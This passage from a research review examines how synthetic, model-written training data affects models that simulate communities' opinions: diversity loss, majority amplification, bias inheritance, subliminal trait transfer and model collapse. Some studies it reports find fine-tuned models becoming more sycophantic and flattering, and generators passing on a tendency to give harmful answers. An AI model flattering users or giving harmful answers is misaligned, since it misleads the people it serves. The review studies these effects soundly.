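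| Preference-trained model, further tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

The base model's answers varied more than people's, and instruction tuning cut the variation by half while adding less than one percentage point of accuracy. Some of the base model's variety was probably noise, since its wrong answers were further off on average than the tuned models' wrong answers. Even so, of all the models in the study, its answers were distributed most like people's.

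Nearly all the loss of variety occurred during instruction tuning, which involves no reward, and the preference stage restored a little. This is evidence against reward training as the only cause. Instruction tuning normally uses cross-entropy, which trains the model to match its demonstrations, so the model likely learned the uniformity from them.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, provide evidence for this from Ai2's Olmo 3 models. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, across 15 tasks that included summarising, mathematics, stories and contested topics. One version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by just two other models, and this supervised stage removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Ai2 then trained a second version from the first, using answers from a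 wider range of sources, which brought diversity back up to 38% below the base model's. Later preference training removed another 23 percentage points.

Several other versions skipped the supervised and preference stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and coding. On average, they kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always narrow a model's answers, and supervised training can widen them.

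The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the data, because the second version began from the first and its examples also differed in format. Some of the lost variety was also in wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop in diversity remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone. But training shouldn't remove minority opinions as if they were errors, and the first version's diversity fell by 78% on the contested topics in the PRISM dataset.

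### When the training data is real survey answers

Ziaei trained the Tulu model on 100,000 real survey answers, and it became the most accurate of the 16 models tested, but its answers also became less varied. For a developer with grounded demonstrations, this is the most troubling result in Ziaei's table, where it appears in the last row.

Accuracy and variety conflict partly because of how Ziaei measures accuracy. A student that always says no matches a randomly chosen islander 60% of the time, while one that exactly reproduces the 60–40 split matches only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer who knew the most common answer to each question in each country and always gave it would score 63.2% on Ziaei's test with no variety, which is higher than the best model in the study scored.

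The preference method also pushes toward unanimity. For each respondent, Ziaei marked the person's own answer as chosen and a different answer from someone else as rejected. If people with the same persona split 60–40 on a question with two answers, the majority's answer is the chosen one in 60% of the pairs. Ziaei set β at 0.05, so training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A model that started with even odds would then give the majority's answer 99.97% of the time, even though its training data represented everyone in proportion. One pass through the data may not get that far, but it pushes the model toward the majority's answer.

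Ziaei's experiments on a smaller assistant model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B, allow a comparison of training methods.

| Further training of Qwen 3.5 9B | Exact matches | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 0.73 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.9% | 0.68 |
| Preference pairs | 53.0% | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for accuracy | 38.6% | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for common answers | 47.5% | 0.21 |

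Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy about as much as preference training but reduced variety less. The last two rows come close to a direct test of the derivation. Ziaei gave higher rewards to answers that more people in a country had given, hoping to bring the model closer to the human distribution. But a model maximizes that reward by giving the most common answer every time, and the variety of its answers collapsed. A reward for matching individual respondents barely changed anything.

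### Nigeria and the limits of the test

The Tulu model tuned on survey answers kept 11% of the spread in human answers for Nigeria, 16% for Ethiopia and 25% for Kenya, compared with 70% to 87% for Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. The base model showed no gap between the Western countries and the others, so the gap opened during instruction tuning. Ziaei suggests that training text contains less about the countries that lost the most spread, but did not measure this, and the gap nearly vanishes in the Qwen models.

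A value taught to an assistant can override a persona. For example, when asked whether it is ever justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the tuned Tulu model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. GPT-4o also gave the same answer for everyone. Real Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never and 10 means always, with a standard deviation of 2.95. A company may want its assistant to express this view, but the model's task was to report what other people had said.

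The test used only six questions, so Nigeria's figure depends on very few of them, and this question alone contributed a zero. Two of the six also belong to an index Ziaei used to describe the respondents' values, but leaving them out did not change the overall pattern. All prompts were in English. The stage-by-stage comparison covers one family of models, and other instruction data might have had a different effect.

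Ziaei also used greedy decoding, which always selects the model's most likely answer. A model that correctly gave "no" a 60% probability would still answer no every time, so the main results could overstate how narrow the models' probabilities are. Ziaei checked this for the two models trained on preference pairs from the survey by raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. Only 3.7% of the Tulu model's answers changed. Dispersion retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51 for Tulu and from 0.62 to 0.65 for Qwen, so the narrowness was in the models' probabilities.

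Ziaei concludes that temperature cannot recover the lost spread, but tested no temperature above 1. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, so undoing a power of 11 would take a temperature of 11. Higher temperatures might work for single-number survey answers, but probably not for written demonstrations, since GPT-4's prose broke down at 1.4 in Wang and colleagues' test.

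Sending a random 5% of the questions to a Qwen model that had not trained on the survey worked better. On a held-out part of the test, dispersion retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62, while accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Dispersion retention for Nigeria rose from 0.13 to 0.36. But this Qwen model was already an assistant model, and its answers matched those of real respondents only 39% of the time, so some of the recovered variety was probably error.

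Ziaei also tried two prompts on GPT-4o. Asking it to answer as a randomly drawn person instead of a typical one raised retention from 0.61 to 0.68. Asking it to state how answers would be distributed, and then sampling from that distribution, raised retention to 1.34, which made the answers too varied. The second method brought the answers closer to the human distribution overall but greatly exaggerated disagreement about how important family is, on which nearly everyone agrees.

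### When the model also writes the person

These personas came from real respondents. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind CultureLLM) studied what happens as a model invents more of the persona. The first personas had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. In the next version, a model added facts such as education and occupation from fixed lists. It then added political views and leisure interests in its own words. In the last version, it wrote a free description from the census details alone. Six open models produced about a million personas in total.

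The simulated elections moved further from the real results as the model wrote more of each persona. With Llama 3.1 70B, personas built only from census data came closest to the 2024 presidential election, while free-form descriptions produced a Democratic victory in every state. The simulations also drifted left for 2016 and 2020, although those results were probably in the training text. Prompts that asked for neutrality made little difference. Models from one company also showed the drift when they answered as personas written by another company's model, which suggests that much of it came from the descriptions themselves.

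The descriptions were increasingly cheerful. They often contained words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and the researchers noticed that words about hardship were missing. On the island, the mother whose sons left to find work would not appear. The generator might instead turn a 50-year-old woman into a proud volunteer at the harbour festival who cares about the sea, and a second model would then reasonably infer that she opposes the ships.

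Li and colleagues did not compare these descriptions with equally detailed ones written by people, so it is hard to tell the effect of more detail from the effect of having a model write them. Michailidis and colleagues found that detail from real people can also distort answers when personas are based on survey responses. The direction of the drift also depends on the generator. One chat model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right. All the generators had been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show whether the cheerfulness came from that stage or from the original training text.

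### Different generators, similar answers

If each model had its own habits, a developer could use several and hope that their biases cancelled out. To test how different models are, Jiang and colleagues had 25 of them each write 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from chatbot users. They then measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

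Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, nearly all the models compared it to a river or a weaver. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. Individual models also repeated themselves. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

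These figures have no human baseline. Many people would also compare time to a river, and any two product descriptions for the same phone case will have something in common. The requests also did not ask the models to speak for a group, so the study cannot show that the islanders they write would be equally alike.

Jiang and colleagues do not establish why the models' outputs converge. The cause could be shared training text, similar post-training, or training on one another's output. In any of these cases, five models may describe much the same islander, and their agreement would be weak evidence that real islanders are like that.

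## Does a model trained on the examples inherit their faults?

Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model toward the mix of answers in its training set, so we should expect it to learn the set's mistakes too. But it may not copy them exactly, because its earlier training also affects its answers, it sees a limited number of examples, and it has to answer questions that none of them covered. It could repeat a stereotype from the examples, leave it out or exaggerate it.

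The best test would train two copies of the same model on answers to the same questions, one copy on answers written by a community's members and the other on answers written by a language model. Comparing each copy's answers to new questions with the members' own answers would show which copy represents them better. The closest published studies each lack part of this test. Some compare data from people and models but don't ask the trained model to speak for a group, while others train models to speak for groups but have no human-written examples for comparison.

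### Human-written and model-written training data

*Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) tested classifiers trained on examples written by a language model. They did worse on more subjective tasks and, within a task, on more subjective items. The model's examples also varied less than real ones, particularly on subjective tasks. One proposed reason is that the "right" label on such a task may just be the majority's view, which a model trained to stay neutral could reproduce poorly. The study used generators that are now obsolete, and it trained classifiers rather than models that speak for a group. Its findings may still apply, because a community's opinions are highly subjective.

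Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to the ideal test in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They began with 2,833 training examples based on international opinion surveys, each pairing a question with the average human answer. They then had Llama 3.1 8B answer survey questions in persona, and trained the same model on mixtures in which its own answers made up 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the examples. The simplest prompt told the model to answer as a person influenced by, for example, Spanish culture, much like what an ordinary developer would write. Other prompts added an age and gender, gave only a name such as María, or set two people against each other.

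Training sets with 10% or 20% model-written answers generally improved scores for all four cultures (Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish) on tasks such as spotting spam and offensive language. But scores for detecting attacks on particular groups, such as misogyny and homophobia, fell even when the model-written share was small, and kept falling as it grew. The trained models also wrote stories about characters with names from each culture. They used more negative adjectives for characters with Arabic names when model-written answers made up 20% or 50% of the training set, and fewer for characters with Spanish names at every share.

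Because the harm grew with the share of model-written answers, those answers probably caused it. The model's answers also differed more from people's answers about Arabic and Chinese culture than about Portuguese and Spanish culture, which fits the results for the stories. But none of the tests asked a student what Arabs or Spaniards think, so we don't know whether training made it less accurate about their opinions.

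Li and colleagues' experiments on gender show that it is hard to predict what a student will inherit, and that counting the women in the examples is not enough. When Llama wrote short biographies without instructions about gender, it produced more women than men in five of six professions. Students trained on these biographies nevertheless got worse at recognising women's professions and better at recognising men's. They also suggested higher salaries for everyone, but the increase was larger for men. In a bigger experiment with GPT-4o mini, suggested salaries rose for women and fell for men.

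The most direct comparison of human and synthetic data about cultures uses pictures. *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* (Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately for each of 16 countries. The training pictures showed everyday activities and were either real or made by other image models. People from ten of the countries compared the results and preferred the version trained on synthetic pictures 62.1% of the time.

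Malakouti and colleagues also applied only part of what the model had learned. They subtracted the original model's parameters from the trained model's, multiplied the difference by 0.7 and added the result to the original parameters. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well the pictures suited the culture and how much they exaggerated it.

| Activities | Training pictures | Share of training applied | Cultural fit | Exaggeration |
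|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | None | – | 3.44 | 2.28 |
| Seen in training | Real | 100% | 3.73 | 2.40 |
| Seen in training | Synthetic | 100% | 4.49 | 2.39 |
| Seen in training | Real | 70% | 3.89 | 1.94 |
| Seen in training | Synthetic | 70% | 4.56 | 2.00 |
| New | None | – | 3.42 | 2.35 |
| New | Real | 70% | 3.51 | 2.42 |
| New | Synthetic | 70% | 3.70 | 2.44 |
| New | Synthetic | 100% | 3.62 | 2.78 |

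Real and synthetic pictures led to almost the same exaggeration when the researchers applied the training in full. Training a model on one country at a time may therefore encourage exaggeration whether the pictures are real or synthetic. Applying only 70% of the training reduced exaggeration below its original level for familiar activities, but not for new ones.

The human data may have been at a disadvantage, because real pictures are hard to find for some countries and web searches return irrelevant ones. A well-made synthetic picture of a handshake could easily teach more than a badly chosen photograph. The same could happen with text if a developer's only human examples of island opinion were a few careless forum posts. But synthetic text is harder to check than a picture of a handshake, because a developer can't tell from a plausible answer whether islanders hold that opinion.

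The form of the model-written data also matters. In *CulturePark* (2024), models trained on simulated conversations between people from different cultures moderated content better than models trained on lists of reasons that GPT-4 wrote directly. The comparison covered Chinese, Korean and Turkish cultures and included no conversations between real people.

### What passes from generator to student

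Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, tested whether student models come to resemble the models that wrote their training examples. They had two generators, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, each answer 52,000 everyday requests that weren't particularly about social groups, then trained three students on each set of answers, giving six combinations.

Training changed the students, but it did not always make them more like the generator. When Llama 2 13B trained on answers from a smaller Llama 2 model, its disability bias score rose from 7.7% to 13.9%. In other cases, a student became less biased after training on answers from a more biased model. Toxicity also rose by at least 8% in five of the six students, and the largest increase was 40%. Shimabucoro and colleagues did not train any students on human-written answers for comparison, and they cite earlier work in which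 ordinary fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training. The increase in toxicity may therefore come from further training of any kind.

Preferences passed on more predictably. After training on another model's answers, students agreed with that model more often about which of two answers was better, by up to 13 percentage points. Their agreement with human judges depended on the generator. Llama 2 7B's agreement rose from about 52% to 56% after training on Mixtral's answers, while Mixtral's fell from about 67% to 57% after training on Llama's. This would be a problem for a developer who uses the student to screen the next batch of examples, because the student would tend to approve what its generator would have approved.

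A model can even pick up a trait from examples that have nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning, in a paper of that name. In one experiment, a model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed anything that wasn't a number. They then trained a copy of the model, without the instruction, on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

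This works when the generator and the student start from the same base model, and the reason is mathematical. Suppose that both begin with the same parameters and that a small change δ gives the generator its trait. On any input, the generator's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to changes in the parameters. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is

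step = η JᵀJδ

where η is the step size. To see whether this step points the same way as the generator's change, multiply the two together:

δ · step = η‖Jδ‖²

The result can't be negative, so whatever the input is about, the step never moves the student away from the generator's change, and it usually moves the student partly in the same direction. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so its step has no such connection with δ. In the experiments, traits generally did not pass between models with different starting parameters.

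Deleting stereotyped sentences from the examples might therefore not be enough if a developer builds the generator and the student from the same base model. Using an unrelated generator should largely prevent this kind of transfer, though the student would still learn any stereotype written in the text. In the experiments, generators passed on a liking for animals and trees and a tendency to give harmful answers. The experiments did not test stereotypes about communities.

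### Survey answers in a model's words

The student models that Zhao and colleagues trained on Pew answers also learned from generated text, because GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, worded the replies. Combining four small models, 13 groups and three methods gave 156 versions to test. Training never rewarded minority answers within a group. The data also had no political group for people who leaned toward neither party, and it put divorced, separated and widowed people in a single group.

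Training on preference pairs improved the match for every group. Where groups disagreed, it also made the students slightly less likely to choose other groups' answers, so they had not just learned to favour generally popular answers.

But the gaps between groups widened, even though the groups compared had equal numbers of training pairs. The original models matched Democrats better than Republicans, and Democrats gained about 6 percentage points more, which roughly doubled the gap. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much and overtook them. People who had never married gained 3.6 points more than married people. The differences by education and income were too small to be sure of. Each version was trained only once, so repeating the training could change the size of these gaps.

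Zhao and colleagues don't treat the unequal gains as proof of unfairness, because a group may be harder to learn if its members disagree more or its opinions are further from the original model's. They also suggest that training toward Republican answers has to overcome the models' existing lean to the left, but they didn't test this. The study can't show how much the model's wording contributed, because they didn't train any students on replies written by people from the groups.

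The students also changed in conversations unrelated to the survey questions. Zhao and colleagues measured sycophancy (undue agreement with the user) on questions that didn't name a group. They used about 2,000 factual questions and 200 Reddit posts by people who, according to other Reddit users, had behaved badly in a dispute. In some of the factual questions the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's answer, whatever it was.

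Students trained for Republicans became less validating toward the people who wrote the posts in all four models, and students trained for Democrats became more validating in three. The gap was about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Other aspects of sycophancy often moved in the opposite direction. Students trained for Democrats were less willing to accept the writer's account of the dispute and less likely to give up a correct answer when challenged. A developer who averaged the measures into one score would miss much of the change because increases and decreases cancel out.

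Some of this may be a change in moral views rather than a stronger tendency to please. A student model that has learned one side's opinions about family duty will judge a family quarrel differently. On the island, a student trained on examples that oppose the cruise ships might become less sympathetic to a hotel owner who asks for advice about a noisy guest.

The students most clearly inherited the generator's bluntness. Zhao and colleagues had told GPT-OSS-120B to argue for one option without hedging. All 52 versions trained on these replies by supervised fine-tuning hedged less on the Reddit posts, by more than one point out of five. Training on preference pairs changed how much the students hedged very little. Zhao and colleagues suggest that preference training stays closer to the original model because it compares the student with a frozen copy. Another possible explanation is that the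 same generator wrote both replies in each pair in the same blunt style, so they differed mostly in opinion.

If that is right, a developer could teach a group's opinions without the generator's style by using pairs in which the same model wrote both answers. These pairs would still exaggerate the majority, for the reasons given earlier.

The persona prompt in this study was an especially weak alternative to training because it described the user as having the group's persona and never told the model to answer as a member of the group.

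### Side effects of human data

Training on human data often produces unequal gains and sycophancy too, so these problems don't count against model-written examples in particular. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models with survey respondents from the United States, Poland and China, divided into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They then trained each model on fewer than 1,200 examples based on survey answers from the five groups it represented worst. For Bielik, a Polish model, the gap between the model's and people's answers shrank by 16.8%, and all five groups benefited. But the groups it represented worst were now older Chinese people instead of older Americans. A developer who tested only the groups in the training data would have seen the improvement but missed this change.

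Training on survey data can also make a model's answers less varied. The tuning on World Values Survey answers described earlier had this effect on some models. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that six models matched cultural groups better but responded less to differences between personas.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, examined whether students trained on different cultures' survey answers become suitably different from one another. They trained a separate student for each of ten cultures on the survey data and rewordings used in CultureLLM, then tested every student on every culture's examples of offensive language. Ideally, the Korean student would do best on the Korean test and the Turkish student on the Turkish one. Their score for this is

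C-DIST = (1/n) Σ Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ

where n is the number of cultures and Mⱼᵢ is the result of culture j's student on culture i's test. For example, if the Korean student scores 38 on the Korean test and the best of the ten students scores 50, Korea contributes 0.76. A culture whose own student does best contributes 1.

They repeated the training with articles from Wikipedia and with NormAd, a collection of social norms and everyday situations that illustrate them.

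| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey answers and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All of them | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey answers alone can make cultures look alike, and that stories about norms help to keep them distinct. Stories raised the score for all three models, although adding Wikipedia as well cancelled the benefit. But the score doesn't measure whether the students differ. Ten identical students would get the same result on each test, so every culture would contribute 1 and the total would be perfect. Llama's score of 0.76 means that students trained for other cultures often beat a culture's own student, not that the ten students had become the same.

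The survey data itself is better evidence that cultures look alike. When Adilazuarda and colleagues mapped it by meaning, the Arabic and Chinese data formed separate clusters, while many other cultures overlapped. The overlap isn't surprising, since all the cultures answered the same questions on the same scales. A model trained on such data can learn that Koreans and Greeks give slightly different numbers, but not what a Korean would consider rude.

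A model's test scores may improve because it gives fewer unusable answers, not because it has learned about a culture. Before training, 21% of the Llama assistant's answers were unusable, for instance because it ignored the instructions. Training on survey answers cut that to 11%, yet its average test score fell from 30.0 to 28.0. The base version of Llama improved from 23.8 to 27.2, but it also gave fewer unusable answers. Fewer unusable answers could also explain some of the gains that Li and colleagues reported for CultureLLM.

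People's choices can also teach a model to flatter them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the ratings that 1,500 people had given models' replies for the PRISM dataset. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and another also learned an individual code for each person. Two years after the original study, 530 of the participants returned to talk to both versions without knowing which was which. They also talked to the original model and to one whose prompt described them.

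After seeing one reply from each model, participants chose the individual version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning what people in general like, and knowing the individual added little. On ten-point scales, the fine-tuned versions were also 0.5 points more sycophantic than the others and 0.6 points more inclined to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with both traits. The training involved no simulated people, so replacing a generator's judgements with real ones would not have prevented these increases.

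### Invented people and real preferences

The best evidence for synthetic training data comes from *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), which used more than a million model-generated preferences to train a student model for real people. The student predicts what else a user would like from a few choices the user has made between pairs of answers.

For general questions, the researchers started with combinations of age, gender and location, and had a model write 30 personas for each combination, 1,500 in total. GPT-4o wrote questions, some for everyone and some for people with a particular trait. Other models then listed several viewpoints on each question and wrote an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, the viewpoints might include watching videos, buying a recipe book and taking a class. Finally, a model compared answers in pairs and chose one on behalf of each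 persona. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where the order changed the choice.

Asking for viewpoints made the answers more varied. Answers to the same question from a single model at a temperature of 1.0 had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. Asking for viewpoints reduced this to 0.78, and also using several models reduced it further, to 0.71.

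Many personas were too brief to determine a choice. If a description did not mention food, the judging model might choose a vegan recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. In these cases, the researchers had a model choose at random and add a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice in future. The average entropy of the choices fell from 0.64, which corresponds to choosing one answer about two-thirds of the time, to 0.13, which corresponds to choosing it about 97% of the time.

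This method makes the personas more consistent than real people, a fault earlier studies found in models' survey answers. But choosing at random should also weaken stereotypes. A generator that picks a retired islander's diet will probably pick fish every time, while random choice would make some islanders vegan.

Across three kinds of task, the trained student beat an unpersonalised model in 87% of comparisons judged by a model on behalf of synthetic users. Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people, who labelled some pairs and judged the student's answers to 11 questions. The student won 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% of comparisons with one fine-tuned on the varied answers. Personalisation learned entirely from synthetic users therefore also worked for real people, though the overall win rate was lower, at about 70%.

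It is less clear how much of that margin came from personalisation. In the synthetic test on general questions, the personalised student won 82.6% of comparisons against the original, while a model trained with the same standard preference method, but apparently without seeing the user's choices, won 72.4%. The human test did not include the standard version, so some of the 68% may reflect answers nearly everyone would prefer. The *PRISM-X* results, where personalisation added little to pooled training, make this more plausible.

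The researchers also limited their experiments to subjects such as travel and avoided questions of value, partly because personalisation could reinforce a user's biases. An error about someone's taste in holidays does less damage than one about a community's view of its harbour.

The student also saw a few real choices by the person it was serving. If training had taught it that older people dislike video lessons, an older user who chose a video would be evidence against that. A student trained on a group's label to answer as "an islander" sees no real islander's choices, so it gets no such evidence. FSPO shows that synthetic examples can teach a model how to learn about people, which is easier than teaching it the facts about a particular group.

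### When simulated people choose the better answer

FSPO's 87% came from simulated users, and developers often use simulated people both to test student models and to label their training pairs. Kirk and colleagues checked how well this works by giving GPT-4o the demographic details, values and wishes for AI behavior of each participant in *PRISM-X* and having it play that person. In one version it ranked the real person's four conversations, and in another it held its own conversations first.

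The simulated people ranked the four models much as the real people did. Their overall preferences correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or 0.99, although a high correlation is easy to get with only four models. The version that read the real conversations swapped the top two models, which were close together in the human results as well.

Individual judgements were much less accurate. The simulated person picked the real person's favourite 40.1% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32.3% of the time after having its own conversations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People aren't perfectly consistent themselves, since the favourite implied by their ratings matched the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time.

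Kirk and colleagues also compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of models that two rankings place in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). Four models make six pairs, so τ = (C − D)/6. If there are no ties, C + D = 6, and the share of pairs in the same order is

C/6 = (1 + τ)/2

The simulated people who read the real conversations ordered 61% of the pairs as the real person did (average τ = 0.22). Those who held their own conversations matched the real person on about 56% (τ = 0.11). Real people agreed with themselves on about 79% of pairs. A developer who replaced participants with GPT-4o would therefore get training labels that differ from the person's ordering in about four pairs out of ten.

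Random errors can largely cancel out over a million pairs, which may be why such labels are still useful for training, but errors in the same direction do not. The simulated people were far more alike than the participants, and a model's position on the screen influenced them much more. Singh and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which corrects for the effect of position but would not reveal it if 50 simulated islanders all chose the same answer because GPT-4o gave them all the same tastes.

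## What happens when trained models write the next round of examples?

In recursive training, a developer who has trained a student to answer as an islander can use that student to generate examples for the next one, and repeat the process with each new student. A minority's view can disappear by chance, because no example in some round expresses it, or because each round of training favours the majority a little more. Writing more examples protects against chance losses but not against the steady shift toward the majority.

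### Bad luck and a steady push

Suppose 5% of islanders would accept the cruise ships only in winter. The probability that 50 random demonstrations all leave out this view is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. More generally, something with a share of π is missing from n random examples with probability (1 − π)ⁿ (Le, 2026, *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*).

If each student reproduces the mix in its 50 examples exactly and then writes 50 more, the view could be lost again, and the risk is often higher because fewer examples express it. If only one example expressed the view, the chance that none of the next 50 will is 36%. Overall, the view has disappeared by the second round about 20% of the time and by the tenth about 63% of the time. With 500 examples per round, it has disappeared by the tenth round only about 1% of the time.

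Chance changes the view's share in each experiment, yet the average over many such experiments stays at 5%, because the view becomes far more common in some of them than it is on the island, which offsets the losses in others. But once the view has vanished, a student trained only on the examples cannot bring it back without new data from islanders.

The steady drift toward majority views comes from training that sharpens a model's answers, which preference training can do by raising the odds of each answer to a power above 1. If 30% of islanders hold a view and every round uses a power of 1.5, the first round lowers the view's odds from 0.43 (0.3/0.7) to 0.28, which is a share of 22%. The next two rounds reduce the share to 13% and 5%. A larger training set doesn't help, because the models trained on it only learn the distorted mix more precisely.

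Fresh human data can stop the decline. Let s be the view's share of the training set, and let g(s) be its share of the student's answers after sharpening:

g(s) = s¹·⁵ / (s¹·⁵ + (1 − s)¹·⁵)

If islanders write half of every round's examples and the previous student writes the other half, the share settles where

s = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × g(s)

The solution is about 21%, which is the view's share of the training set. Each student still sharpens what it learns, so the view makes up only about 12% of the students' own answers, less than half its real share on the island.

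### Replacing human data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues called this kind of decline "model collapse". They reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose information about the original data, starting with rare content.

The dispute since then has largely been about what happens to the human data. In the basic experiment, each model's output replaces all the earlier training data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead added each new round of output to the human data and all the earlier output, and found that this avoided collapse.

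Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) objected that researchers were using "model collapse" to mean different things. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that they catalogued eight definitions. They also argued, according to Jarvis, Klein and colleagues in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), that the most catastrophic results often come from the unrealistic practice of discarding old data, and that humanity might train trillions of models before noticing a collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues still accept that rare data will be lost, and call the loss of diversity "a real issue".

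Le compared the two practices using very simple models that predict each word from the two before it. The models learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or from *Moby-Dick*, with 30,000 words and punctuation marks in each of 12 generations after the first. Le then counted how many of the book's rarer words remained in the training text. For Darwin, 20% of the rarer words in the first training text remained when each model learned only from the previous one. With 10% fresh human text in every generation, 49% remained, with half fresh text, 86% did, and with all past data kept, all of them did.

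A calculation that assumed only chance predicted these losses almost exactly. The simple models therefore lost words because a small sample can miss rare words, just as it can miss rare opinions, and not because the models made common words more likely.

A pretrained language model behaved differently. In each of ten generations, Le fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-125m, the small model from Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. By chance alone, 33% of the rare words should have survived, but 59% did, probably because every generation started from a model that had already learned them. A view missing from the demonstrations might also survive if the base model learned it in pretraining. That is plausible for a common political opinion but unlikely for a local suspicion about the mayor's cousin.

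Keeping old data works well against losing a view by chance, because any view in the original examples stays in the training set. It works less well against sharpening. The table continues the worked example and shows how often the students express the view that 30% of islanders hold. Every round has the same number of examples.

| Training data for each new student | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
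|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous student's answers only | 22% | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| All earlier data, including the first human set | 22% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Half new human answers, half previous student's | 22% | 17% | 15% | 12% |

Under the second policy, the human examples stay in the set but make up a slowly shrinking share of it. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about a community's demonstrations. Accumulating examples prevents the dramatic failure, but a minority can still fade if the training method favours the majority.

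Filters can do the same damage without preference training. When Le kept the generated text that looked most probable compared with separate human text from the book, only 2% of Darwin's rare words remained, versus 20% when Le kept a random half. A developer who discards demonstrations that sound unlike a typical islander is applying a similar filter.

Copying has another cost if the community changes its mind. Le combines this with ordinary loss in one formula for the share of knowledge that a line of models holds in the long run:

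share held = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

Here φ is the chance that fresh data supply an item, σ is the chance that copying preserves it, and u is the chance that it stops being true between rounds. Suppose fresh data supply 40% of the island's opinions. If copying loses 10% of the rest each round and no opinions change, the models hold 87% of the island's opinions. They also hold 87% if copying is perfect but 10% of opinions change each round. The other opinions are simply missing in the first case, whereas in the second the models confidently express opinions that islanders have given up.

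Le tested this with 2,000 invented facts that changed at a set rate. The faster the facts changed, the more outdated answers the models gave. Models that started from the previous generation's parameters retained more facts when nothing changed, but they also retained more facts that were no longer true.

"Fresh human data" may also become harder to find. Le points out that people increasingly consult models instead of finding things out for themselves, and then write the text that trains the next models. Some of the outsiders in Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's study probably used a chatbot to describe other people's lives, so developers cannot assume that paid contributors always write in their own words.

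### Do tendencies grow from round to round?

The sharpening example assumed that every round pushes in the same direction with the same force. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether real training does this. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, cynicism about human nature and superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's answers. GPT-4o mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if its score was at least 15 points above the first model's in the fourth round or later.

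With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. Some grew, but small changes in the setup could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and each later one from 30 or 40, but with 26 initial examples it dropped almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger sets of examples kept a trait steady, in one case for at least 20 rounds. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers to users, only 12 of 270 runs showed growth. Growth also tended to ruin the text, and one model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

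Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. When they carried the trained parameters over to the next round, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, but traits mostly did not grow when every round restarted from the original model.

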